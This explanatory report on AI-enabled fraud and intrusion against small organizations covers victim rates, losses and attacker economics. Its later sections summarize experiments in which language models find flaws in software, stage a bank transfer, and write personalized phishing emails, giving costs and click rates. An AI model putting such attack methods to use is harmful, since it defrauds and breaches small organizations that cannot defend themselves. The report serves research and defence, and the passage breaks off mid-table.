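# AI-enabled fraud and intrusion against small organizations: who is hit, who pays and who could prevent it

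## What makes an organization too small to defend itself

AI-enabled fraud and intrusion are crimes in which someone uses an AI model to trick people out of money or get into their computers. Fraud and intrusion are much older than these models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to keep the same goals but pursue them faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). As attacks take less work, smaller hauls become worth an attacker's time. More small organizations (businesses, charities, clinics, schools and local authorities with few or no security staff) then become targets.

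A dental practice with twelve people, for example, might have a firewall, which filters traffic between its network and the internet. A large cloud company runs its email, a specialist firm supplies its patient records software, and a local IT firm comes when something breaks. The practice manager pays the bills from its bank account between other jobs. Nobody there works on security, and nobody monitors the network overnight. If the practice dislikes a clause in the records supplier's contract, it can either sign anyway or find another supplier.

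Small healthcare organizations generally lack dedicated IT and security staff and rely on outside firms and cloud services, according to *Technical Volume 1* (2023), a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services. The outside firm is usually called a managed service provider, a company that runs computers, and sometimes security, for many customers. It may be a local contractor that offers a few services or a firm that takes over everything. A practice that assumes its help desk contract includes monitoring may find out during an attack that it doesn't.

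### From first contact to loss

An intrusion is unauthorized entry into an organization's computers or accounts. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) divides it into four stages called survey, delivery, breach and affect. In the survey stage, the attacker looks for a weakness, often by scanning large parts of the internet for devices with a known flaw. The practice's firewall turns up on a list, though the attacker may never have heard of the practice. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use the weakness, for instance by connecting to the exposed device or emailing a link to a member of staff. In the breach stage, the attacker exploits the flaw or logs in with a stolen password.

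In the last stage, the attacker explores the practice's systems, tries to take over an administrator's account, and arranges a way back in. In a ransomware attack, the attacker then locks the practice's data, often after copying it so they can threaten to publish it, and demands payment. The practice can't use its appointment book, X-rays or records until it restores a backup or pays.

Few of these attacks take great skill. NCSC distinguishes bespoke tools, which an attacker develops for a particular purpose, from commodity tools, which anyone can find online. A bespoke tool usually becomes a commodity once other people discover its use, sometimes within days, so a practice whose IT firm installs updates once a month can be attacked before the next update. Criminals can also get ready-made ransomware as a service. NCSC and the National Crime Agency concluded in *Ransomware, extortion and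 the cyber crime ecosystem* that even in 2023 criminals no longer needed advanced knowledge of computing. Older methods also still work. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or deception.

Payment fraud, which insurers call funds transfer fraud, means getting an organization or its bank to send money to a criminal's account. It often starts with business email compromise, in which the criminal takes over or imitates a work email account. The *Advisory to Financial Institutions on E-Mail Compromise Fraud Schemes* (2016) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes three stages: getting into an email account and gathering information from it, sending false payment instructions, and getting someone else to carry them out.

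A criminal might pose as the dental practice's supplier of filling materials, writing from either the supplier's real mailbox or an address that differs by one character. The message gives new bank details for future invoices. The practice manager updates the record and pays the next invoice to the criminal's account. The criminal doesn't need to break into the practice's computers. The practice itself instructs its bank to make the payment, whereas in an account takeover the criminal operates the bank account directly.

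Such transfers often cannot be reversed. FinCEN had more success in recovering money when victims or banks reported the fraud within 24 hours, and the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) urges victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately. But the practice may not suspect fraud until the real supplier asks about an unpaid invoice weeks later. The FBI lists small local businesses among the targets, and the *BEC Slick Sheet*, a law-enforcement handout, also lists churches and school systems.

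### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, a former head of security in banking and state government, coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011. SC Media, a trade publication, describes it as the threshold below which a company cannot effectively protect itself. Nather and Ellis (2013) brought the idea to a wider audience with *Living Below the Security Poverty Line*, a session at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering. The idea came from Nather's own experience. She told O'Donnell-Welch, in *Q&A*, that she had started a state government job with "a literal budget of zero, and no people".

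In *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, Levy divides the line into four parts: money, expertise, capability and influence. Expertise means having people who can decide what to buy, set it up and run it, and even experts disagree about what is needed. In a summary of another Nather talk, Jisc, the British technology body for universities and colleges, mentions a survey that asked security specialists for the minimum set of tools. Their answers ranged from four tools to thirty-one.

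Capability means being able to act. An organization that does not run its own network cannot secure it, however much it knows, and a dentist cannot rewrite the software in an X-ray machine. Influence is the power to make suppliers change. Nather wanted buyers to press their providers to include multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof besides the password, in the basic product instead of selling it as an extra. A practice with twelve logins probably won't get that change, though a hospital chain might.

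The parts don't substitute for one another. If the practice gets a grant but no expert, it will own tools that nobody has configured. If it gets an expert for a week, its contract with the records supplier will still be the same. I think this would be the most useful part of the idea if it were easier to measure.

Levy insists that the line is not a budget figure, and nobody has published a threshold that researchers could use to count the organizations below it.

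Size alone doesn't determine which side of the line an organization falls on. Levy, who writes for the security company Sophos, points to 200-person manufacturers above it and global enterprises below it. Sophos sells to customers of every size and so has a reason to make this argument, but the point holds. Statisticians use headcount as a stand-in for security capacity because they can measure it.

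### Why security weighs more on a small budget

Some security costs hardly change with the size of the organization, so they are higher per employee at a small one. Antivirus software is priced per computer, so its total cost rises roughly with the number of employees, but the cost of round-the-clock monitoring is nearly all fixed. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. That would add over a third to the dental practice's headcount, but only about one person per 3,000 employees at a hospital group of 12,000.

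Free software doesn't remove the problem because, as Jisc notes, someone skilled has to install and run it. Free advice also takes work, because someone has to read it. The HHS guide for small healthcare organizations contains ten practices and 22 sub-practices, including network segmentation, asset inventories and phishing simulations, although HHS says that good security habits need not be complicated or expensive. HHS suggests having the outside IT firm read the guide.

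Small organizations usually handle this by sharing the cost, *F*. If 300 practices use one managed service provider, each pays a small part of it. But they then depend on that provider's competence, and a break-in there can expose all of them.

This argument rests on few measurements. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review of research on security in small and medium-sized firms, covers 53 studies that discuss underinvestment or scarce resources. Only two of them looked at how much the firms spent before calling it too little, and none specified how much would be enough. One study found that smaller firms spent proportionally more than larger ones, as fixed costs would predict, but it covered only Tanzania.

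Other researchers in the same review think that small firms have the money but spend it elsewhere, or that their managers don't know the danger. If they are right, training and warnings should help a good deal. The reviewers also found no research showing that security budgets rise substantially after an attack. This casts some doubt on the idea that managers don't know the danger, since victims do know it, though they may still not know what to buy. Nather criticizes what she calls "scanning and scolding", and *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of Australian small businesses, similarly concludes that security products should be fitted to small firms instead of expecting the firms to adapt.

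### The parties between an AI model and the victim

A dental practice is the last in a line of organizations that could each do something about an attack. The first is the model provider, the company that trains an AI model and offers it to others. In an assessment of the period to 2027, NCSC judged it almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models rather than build their own. The victim may also be using a model. An organization that uses an AI model or agent in its own work is called a deployer, and the practice becomes one when it lets an AI assistant answer its email.

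| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the models it hosts, across many users; nothing once someone runs a downloaded model privately | What the model refuses, who gets access, whom to warn |
| Deployer | What its AI tool does and which data and accounts the tool can reach | The tool's permissions, and which actions need a person's approval |
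| Software or device maker | Flaws in its product and reports from many customers | The code, the settings at delivery, how long updates continue |
| Managed service provider | Its customers' systems, as far as each contract goes | Updates, backups, login rules |
| Bank | Accounts, amounts and past payments, but seldom the email behind a payment | Whether to query, delay or stop a payment |
| Insurer | Claims from many policyholders | Prices, conditions and what the policy covers |
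| Small organization | The email, the invoice and the supplier's usual habits | Whether someone checks before paying, and which suppliers it uses |

No party sees the whole attack. In the false-supplier fraud, the practice knows whom it means to pay but not who owns the new account. The bank that receives the money knows who owns the account but has never dealt with the practice. FinCEN lists a mismatch between the named payee and the account holder as a warning sign.

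### The least-cost avoider

Lawyers and economists call the party that could prevent a given harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, also gives the name "cheapest cost avoider" and traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In the standard illustration, which Lawfare applies to cybersecurity, a railroad's trains set fire to a farmer's hay. If preventing the fires would cost the farmer $1,000 and the railroad $100,000, the farmer is the least-cost avoider. But if the hay is worth $500, paying for the loss is cheaper than either precaution.

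Any harm of this kind raises three questions: which organizations attackers hit, who does the work of prevention and bears the loss when it fails, and who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The answers to the last two can be different parties. In *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse*, Edelman (2010) asked whether the law on online fraud places responsibility with those best able to act.

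The small organization is sometimes best placed to prevent a fraud. When a supplier's bank details change, it can confirm them in a few minutes by calling the number already on file. But a busy person has to remember to call every time, while a bank's computers can compare names on every transfer. The case for relying on someone else is clearer when a firewall's software has a flaw, because the small organization can't write a correction and the maker can write one for all its customers, though someone still has to install it.

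That last step is a problem for the idea, which fits best where one party's care makes everyone else's unnecessary, because security usually needs care from several parties at once. *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) models users and software providers who can both invest in security. It finds that making the provider liable for all damage leads to too little spending on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. In the model, a minimum standard for the provider combined with liability for part of the damage can restore efficiency.

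## Counting victims by size of organization

Most victims of computer intrusion and online fraud are small organizations, yet a large organization is more likely to become a victim in any given year. Small organizations have a lower rate, meaning the chance that an attack hits any one of them within a year, but there are so many of them that they still make up the larger share of recorded victims.

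Both patterns appear in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey run by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It gives the percentage of businesses that noticed at least one breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and the percentage that suffered a cyber crime.

| Size of business | Noticed a breach or attack | Suffered a cyber crime |
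|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 42% | 17% |
| Small (10–49) | 46% | 24% |
| Medium (50–249) | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% |

Of every 1,000 British businesses, excluding sole traders, about 810 are micro, 160 are small and 30 are medium or large, according to DSIT's technical report. At the rates in the table, about 340 of the micro businesses, 74 of the small ones and 20 of the larger ones would notice a breach or attack. About 95% of these victims would have fewer than 50 employees, even though a large business is 1.6 times as likely as a micro business to be a victim. For cyber crime, the share would be about 93%, and a large business would be 2.8 times as likely as a micro business to be a victim.

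The table mostly records emails. A phishing message, which tries to trick staff into opening a file or giving up a password, can count as a "breach or attack" even if nobody fell for it. DSIT's stricter count of cyber crimes leaves out attacks that software stopped, and includes phishing only if someone engaged with the message or the attacker had aimed it at that organization. Even so, 93% of the businesses that suffered a cyber crime had suffered phishing, and only 3% of all businesses had suffered any other kind of cyber crime.

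The survey's main strength is that it samples organizations rather than attacks. The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 randomly chosen businesses and 1,085 randomly chosen charities between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Charities follow the same pattern as businesses, with cyber crime affecting 10% of those with low incomes, 18% of those with middle incomes and 34% of those with high incomes. A separate annex covers schools and colleges, but the survey leaves out other public bodies, including local authorities.

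The survey's main weakness is that organizations can report only the attacks they noticed. A large company with a security team will spot attacks that a twelve-person dental practice would miss, so part of the difference in reported attacks between large and small organizations may reflect better detection. DSIT also suspects that organizations with serious incidents are less willing to be interviewed, though it has no direct evidence of this.

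Canada's official survey shows a similar rise with business size. Statistics Canada (2022) found that cyber security incidents affected 16% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees in 2021, 25% of those with 50 to 249 and 37% of those with 250 or more.

### The 96% figure

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, compiles data on security incidents from around the world every year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that about 96% of ransomware victims whose size was known were small or medium-sized. *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, an article in the trade magazine Smart Industry, misreported this as 96% of "known ransomware victims", a group that also includes victims of unknown size.

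Verizon classifies organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees as small, so a 900-person hospital with its own security staff falls into the same category as a dental practice. DSIT would classify that hospital as large if it were a private business.

The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Verizon dates them between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025. They are not a random sample, and in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) the same team calls its breach data "a sample of convenience".

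Verizon doesn't know the size of most victims. Of 22,625 confirmed breaches of all kinds, 7,153 hit small organizations, 466 hit large ones and 15,006 hit organizations of unknown size. Small organizations make up 94% of the breaches with a known size. Their share of all breaches would be 32% if every victim of unknown size were large, and 98% if every one were small. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 94% figure holds for all breaches only if small organizations are equally common among the victims of unknown size.

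The breaches where the victim's size is known do not seem to represent Verizon's full dataset. Verizon attributes nearly every breach at a small organization to outsiders seeking money, but about 8% of breaches in the full dataset were mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person. Small organizations surely make such mistakes too, so the cases with a known size probably come from contributors who mostly track extortion and theft.

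Data on organization size is also missing more often in some industries than in others. Verizon knew the size of 85% of breached wholesalers, but only 19% of breached educational organizations and 7% of breached public bodies. The comparison by size therefore leaves out most breached schools and local authorities, which are among the organizations least able to defend themselves.

Some attacks also never reach Verizon. Ransomware was involved in 48% of its breaches, or roughly 10,900 cases in 145 countries. DSIT found ransomware attacks at 1% of British businesses, or about 14,000 businesses in a single country. Rounding alone means the estimate could be anywhere from 7,000 to 21,000, and some of those attacks may have failed. The comparison still suggests that Verizon sees a small fraction of the world's ransomware.

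### How much likelier a large firm is to appear

A share of victims becomes informative about risk only once it is set against the share of firms. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) cites an estimate by the US Small Business Administration that 99.9% of businesses are small. Suppose that this is right and that 96% of ransomware victims are small as well. Large firms are then 0.1% of all firms but 4% of victims, 40 times their proportional share. Small firms are 99.9% of firms and 96% of victims, or 0.96 times their share. The comparison between the two is:

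(4% ÷ 0.1%) ÷ (96% ÷ 99.9%) ≈ 42

A randomly chosen large firm is about 42 times as likely to appear among the ransomware victims as a randomly chosen small one. This follows from the same statistic that makes ransomware look like a small-business problem.

The ratio of 42 is fragile because it depends on two very small percentages. It would be about 20 if large firms were 2% of victims instead of 4%, and about 111 if they were 10%. Verizon's data lack sizes for some victims, so the true share could easily differ from 4% by that much.

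The firm counts and victim counts also define "small" differently. The Small Business Administration generally sets the limit at 500 employees and Verizon at 1,000, so a firm with 700 employees is large in the firm data but small in the victim data. Using Verizon's limit for both would raise the ratio. If only 0.05% of firms had more than 1,000 employees, the ratio would be about 83.

Another mismatch works in the opposite direction, because the American total includes millions of businesses with no employees, such as freelance designers, that seldom appear in breach records. If leaving them out raised the large firms' share to 0.3%, the ratio would fall to about 14. The calculation also compares American firms with victims from 145 countries, and there is no simple way to correct for that.

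Unrecorded attacks probably make the difference look larger than it is, too. If a ransomware attack on a small firm were a tenth as likely to reach Verizon's contributors as one on a large firm, the real ratio would be about 4. The difference would disappear only if attacks on small firms were 42 times less likely to enter the data.

Statistics Canada (2024) found that 12% of small businesses affected by an incident in 2023 reported it to the police, compared with 16% of large ones. That difference is far too small to explain a ratio of 42. But these figures cover only incidents that businesses noticed, and Verizon's other contributors include forensic firms and insurers, whose clients have to be able to afford them. Ransomware is hard to overlook because the criminal demands payment. Quiet theft of data is easier to miss, so the same calculation would be less reliable for breaches in general.

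The surveys give much lower ratios, 2.8 for cyber crime in Britain and 2.3 in Canada, partly because they count organizations that had at least one incident. A large company attacked every week counts the same as a dental practice that received one malicious email all year. The surveys also define large organizations as those with 250 or more employees. Large organizations have the higher rate in every one of these datasets, but the size of the difference depends so much on the method that no single ratio deserves much trust.

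### Whether the gap is closing

Cyentia, a research firm, has the longest series of incidents by size of organization, from a study sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The series covers 2008 to 2024. The data come mainly from Zywave, a company that has collected more than 150,000 incidents from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia sorted the victims by annual revenue and compared the number of incidents in each revenue group with the number of firms of that size.

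| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms, 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 |
| More than $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 |

These multiples make sense as ratios of shares, like the 40 and the 0.96 above. A value of 1 would mean that a group's share of incidents equals its share of firms. Cyentia writes that the largest companies had 620 times more incidents than there are companies in the group, which can't be literally true. On that reading, firms under $10 million would have half an incident each, or millions a year in total, but the database gained only about 3,000 incidents a quarter in 2024.

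On that reading, firms under $10 million went from about a quarter of their proportional share to about half. In 2009, a company in the top group had 15,000 times as many recorded incidents as a firm in the bottom group. By 2024, that ratio had fallen by more than 90%, to about 1,200.

Counting incidents can make the largest firms seem more at risk, because one large firm can have many incidents a year. Cyentia therefore also modeled the chance that a firm has at least one. That chance is 3.46 times the overall median for the largest firms and 0.60 times the median for the smallest, so the largest are less than six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident.

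But six is probably too low. The model counts only organizations that appear in the incident database, because Cyentia doesn't know how many organizations exist and wanted a cautious estimate for risk managers. Leaving out firms with no recorded incident, most of which are presumably small, makes small firms look riskier than they are.

Cyentia also gives inconsistent figures for how this probability has changed. According to the key findings, it more than doubled for firms with less than $1 billion in revenue and fell by 50% for those above $100 billion. According to the body of the study, it more than doubled for firms below $100 million and fell by a third for those above $100 billion. In both versions, the risk rose for smaller firms and fell for the largest, but the size of the fall is unclear.

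Cyentia can only speculate about the causes. Criminals may have moved toward easy targets in large numbers, or small firms may have put more of their work online than they could protect while large firms paid for better defenses. Some of the change could also come from which incidents get recorded. Over the same years, disclosure laws spread and ransomware gangs began publishing their victims' names, which would reveal attacks on small firms that had never filed a report.

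In recent surveys, the share of businesses affected has fallen or held steady. In DSIT's figures, the share that noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% in 2023/24 to 43% a year later and was unchanged the year after, while the share that suffered a cyber crime fell from 22% to 20% and then to 19%. HRD's *Fewer than half of Canadian SMEs feel vulnerable to cyber attacks* reports that the share of Canadian businesses affected fell from 21% in 2019 to 16% in 2023. These figures cover businesses of all sizes, but small businesses are so numerous that they largely determine the totals.

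The share of British businesses hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in a year, while ransomware's share of the breaches in Verizon's data rose from 44% to 48%. Ransomware can make up a larger share of breaches even as it hits fewer victims, and the mix of contributors to Verizon's data may also have changed.

The public record shows small firms catching up with large ones over 15 years. It is unclear whether the typical small firm faces a greater risk today than it did three years ago. None of these series separates attacks that used AI from the rest, and the most recent ends in December 2025, before the 2026 models came out.

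### From a median of nothing to a median of $357,000

Estimates of what an attack costs a small firm differ even more than estimates of how often such attacks happen. Cyentia puts the median loss at $357,000 for firms with less than $100 million in revenue and about six times higher, at $2.2 million, for firms with more than $10 billion.

Smaller firms lose more as a share of revenue. For a company with annual revenue above $10 billion, the median loss of $2.2 million is at most 0.022% of that revenue. For a firm below $100 million, the median loss of $357,000 is at least 0.36%, or 16 times as much. If the dental practice took in $2 million a year, a $357,000 loss would be 18% of its revenue, although the median loss for businesses that small may well be lower than for the whole group.

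DSIT found a median cost of £0 for a business's most disruptive breach or attack. Three-quarters of businesses put the cost at £200 or less. The 95th percentile, which only one victim in twenty exceeds, was £4,000 for micro and small businesses and £10,000 for medium and large ones.

Verizon's *Breach Impact Study* draws on 69,683 American insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, supplied by CyberAcuView, an organization that cyber insurers founded. The median loss for firms with revenue under $25 million was about $38,000.

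| Source | Smaller firms covered | Median loss | High-end loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Micro and small British businesses that noticed any breach or attack | £0 | £4,000 (95th percentile) |
| Verizon's claims study | Insured US firms under $25 million in revenue, claims above zero only | About $38,000 | About $1 million (97.5th percentile) |
| Cyentia | Firms under $100 million in revenue, incidents with a publicly known loss | $357,000 | $9.1 million (95th percentile) |

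Most of the gap comes from differences in how cases enter these datasets. DSIT asks a random sample of businesses about their worst incident of the year, and about half of the affected businesses had only phishing, which costs nothing if someone just deletes the email. For cyber crimes other than phishing, DSIT's median cost rose to £250, and the most expensive tenth cost £5,000 or more.

An insurance claim exists only if the victim had a policy and thought the incident worth reporting. Verizon then removed the claims on which the insurer neither paid nor set aside any money, because those losses fell below the deductible and nobody recorded the amounts. About 45% of the claims had no recorded payout. Including the small losses would lower the median.

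Cyentia's loss figures cover only incidents that became public and whose cost became known, often through a lawsuit or a filing with a stock market regulator. Most incidents in the database have no loss figure. A dental practice that pays a technician $3,000 to clean up its computers does not appear in the database.

Journalists write about disasters, so a database built from news coverage consists largely of them. Cyentia showed how strong this effect can be by comparing 2024 incidents picked up by Feedly, a service that monitors news and other online sources, with incidents from the same year in its usual data. The median loss was $28.5 million in the Feedly set and $950,000 in the usual one.

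The British figures have the opposite problem, because a survey of this size can easily miss rare, expensive attacks. The sample includes roughly a thousand affected businesses, so a ruinous loss that hits one victim in a thousand might not appear at all. DSIT adds that many organizations don't track what incidents cost them, which is why it now calls the figures "perceived" costs. An owner who spends a weekend resetting passwords, for example, may well report no cost.

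Most small firms that notice an attack lose little or no money, but a few lose enough to threaten the business. Insurance claims give the best measure of these severe losses. Among firms with annual revenue under $25 million, the costliest tenth of claims reached about 3% of revenue, and the costliest 2.5% exceeded 7%. For larger firms, even the costliest 2.5% stayed within 2%. Verizon considers its figures a minimum because claims exclude uninsured losses and damage to reputation.

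### What insurers see

Insurers also publish figures from their own claims. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) separates frequency, the number of claims per policy, from severity, the average cost per claim.

Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that in the United States, the average claim from businesses with $1 billion or more in revenue rose from $2.2 million to $4.4 million in 2025, while the average for small and medium-sized firms stayed stable. Chubb attributes the rise partly to business interruption and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy.

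In Australia, too, average losses rose fastest among large businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024-25 factsheet for businesses and organisations* (2025) puts the average loss per cybercrime report at A$56,600 for small businesses, up 14% in a year; A$97,200 for medium-sized businesses, up 55%; and A$202,700 for large businesses, up 219%. Medium-sized businesses' losses per attack rose another 45% in 2025–26, according to Insurance Business' *AI will make cyber outages inevitable* (2026). These are averages of self-reported losses, and a single very large loss can change them substantially.

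Large firms also account for much of the total money lost. NetDiligence, which provides cyber risk services to insurers, analyzed 10,402 claims in its *Cyber Claims Study*. According to Mondaq's summary, *NetDiligence releases 2025 cyber claims study report* (2025), companies with $2 billion or more in revenue made 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the costs. The average incident cost $10.3 million at those companies and $246,000 at all the others.

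NetDiligence's category of small to medium enterprises includes firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue, so the $246,000 figure is not a useful guide for a dentist. Canada's survey uses a much lower size limit for small and medium-sized businesses, but the division of costs is similar. According to HRD, businesses spent C$1.2 billion on recovering from incidents in 2023, with large businesses accounting for nearly half and small and medium-sized businesses, as groups, for about C$300 million each.

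Insurers benefit from alarming claims statistics, which help sell policies, but they also have a reason to be accurate, because misjudging losses leads them to set the wrong prices. A more serious limitation is that claims data cover only insured organizations. In Britain, 47% of businesses told DSIT that they had some form of cover, as did 55% of small businesses and 61% of medium ones. Insurers may refuse applicants with poor security or require improvements first, so the worst-protected small organizations are probably missing from the claims data.

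If large firms bear about half the cost, the problem is mainly theirs when measured by national losses, but a smaller loss can do more damage to a small firm. A company with $10 billion in revenue can absorb a $2 million loss without much trouble, whereas losing 7% of revenue can wipe out a small firm's profit for the year. The national total is also a poor measure of the harm at organizations such as charities and clinics, where patients and clients bear part of it when services stop.

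### Who stops an attack in time

Larger organizations seem more likely to stop an attack early, which limits their losses. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped a ransomware attack before the criminals could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. Sophos benefits from this finding because it sells products meant to stop such attacks, but the difference is consistent with the fixed cost of round-the-clock monitoring, which smaller organizations find harder to afford.

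Even the larger organizations failed more often than they succeeded. The organizations that Sophos calls small are at least eight times the size of the dental practice, so the survey is a poor guide to how businesses with a dozen employees fare. Such businesses would probably do worse, because they have no one watching the network at night.

DSIT's data, which extend to smaller businesses, show that 21% of micro businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium businesses and 76% of large ones. Micro businesses had made some progress on prevention, with 43% requiring two-factor authentication, up from 35% a year earlier. But among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share that had carried out a risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan that covered cyber attacks fell from 53% to 44%.

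## Experiments on what an automated attack costs

A short calculation shows why cheaper attacks would bring smaller victims within reach. An attack pays when the chance of success multiplied by the haul exceeds the cost. Dividing the cost by the chance gives the break-even loss, the smallest expected haul at which attacking a target still pays the attacker:

break-even loss = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

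Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs an attacker $500, mostly in working time, and that 2% of attempts succeed. Each success then takes an average of 50 attempts, which cost $25,000, so the attacker has to take at least that much from each victim to break even. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to $5, the break-even amount falls to $250. A dental practice that pays its supplier $4,000 a month, which wouldn't be worth attacking at $500 an attempt, then becomes a good target.

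A cheaper attack can be profitable even if it succeeds less often. If automation halved the chance of success to 1%, the break-even loss would still be only $500.

An attack succeeds here only if the criminal gets paid, which is harder than breaking in. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. A clinic that closes for a week can lose far more than the criminal gains, so a low break-even loss doesn't mean that the attacks do little damage.

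### Why careless people often escape

Economists of crime were studying attackers' costs long before language models could write competent emails. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm despite poor precautions. About 20% of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as their password, but criminals robbed far fewer than 20% of users.

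Their answer is that someone who attacks a crowd earns only the average. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit from *N* targets is:

profit = (1 − *S*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*)

*S* is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. Each *p* is the chance that one target falls for it, each *G* is the gain from that target, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of reaching all the targets. An attacker doesn't know which people use their dog's name as a password, and finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. Because most people are more careful, the attack is unprofitable, which also protects the few who aren't.

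Florêncio and Herley modeled consumers, not firms. But one reason they treated consumers separately was that consumers have nobody with security training watching their networks, and the dental practice doesn't either.

Herley had also distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that take work on every victim. Sending one email to a million people is scalable, whereas spear phishing took work on each victim because it uses information about the recipient. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who work victim by victim reach so few people that they need victims of above-average value and a way to recognize them. On this theory, a small organization gets the mass emails, and a bank gets the tailored ones as well.

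Profitable targets are hard to recognize. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a later article on the same theory, works through a case in which one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. The equivalent ratio for mammograms, after decades of work, is about 14.5. Cheaper attempts would let the attacker choose targets less accurately. If attempts became a hundred times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a feature five times as common would be enough.

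### Tailored attacks on small targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would let attackers tailor attacks to each victim while still reaching a great many victims. Their profit formula, which is simpler than the one above, multiplies the gain per victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the fixed cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it. Attackers can raise the gain by having a model read each victim's files, for instance to find the document the victim would pay most to keep from being published. They can also use a model to look for flaws, which can lower the fixed cost so that software with few users becomes worth attacking.

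Small organizations often depend on such software. The dental practice's records system may have only a few thousand customers, so looking for flaws in it used to be a poor use of an attacker's time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if finding a flaw costs even $1,000, an attacker must be able to reach several thousand users to expect any profit.

Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The run cost $270. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three serious ones. That is $90 per serious flaw, plus the time spent checking false alarms. They still thought it very unlikely that the attack would be profitable, since companies with millions of users were paying outsiders an average of only $501 to report a comparable flaw. The researchers wrote to the developers of the faulty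 extensions. One fixed the problem and none of the others replied.

In another test, which simulated a break-in, a model used a real bank's website to set up a $500 transfer. The computing cost about $3. The bank's customers weren't exposed to this attack because the bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient.

AI was sometimes the more expensive option. Searching half a million old company emails for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100 with a language model and $1.50 with conventional software. The model found twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms, but it was worth the extra money only if a password would sell for more than about 40 cents. Searching the same emails for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars.

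These are early 2025 prices, and the argument depends on prices falling. One of the cheaper models in the tests cost less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 had cost at launch in 2023, and it was better at finding passwords. The paper's view that models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software is also dated. By the time Verizon published its 2026 report, its analysts were seeing AI get better at finding flaws and turning them into attacks.

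### What a click costs

The best-known measurement of AI phishing comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offered them a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. One group received ordinary spam, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information on each person and wrote a personalized email. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the email before it was sent.

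Twelve percent of the people who got the spam clicked on the link, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for the corrected ones. Researching and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per person, while the automated version cost about four cents. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

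Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits, assuming that a successful fraud brings in $136. They had no criminal data on the share of clicks that turn into money, so they used the median rate from legitimate online marketing, 2.35%. At Russian wages, the human expert would earn $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job, and the operator of the automated tool about $95 an hour more. Their figures imply that a fraud must bring in about $216 for the expert to break even, but only about $11 for the tool's operator. Developing the tool would cost roughly $16,000, which takes about 10,000 targets to earn back.

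They think these profits are probably overestimated, because the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. The often-repeated claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from this model and depends on its assumptions. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it doesn't count as a second experiment.

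Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on the 7,741 employees of a German university. They started with only email addresses and used open-weight models on their own computers, as a criminal avoiding a provider's checks would.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
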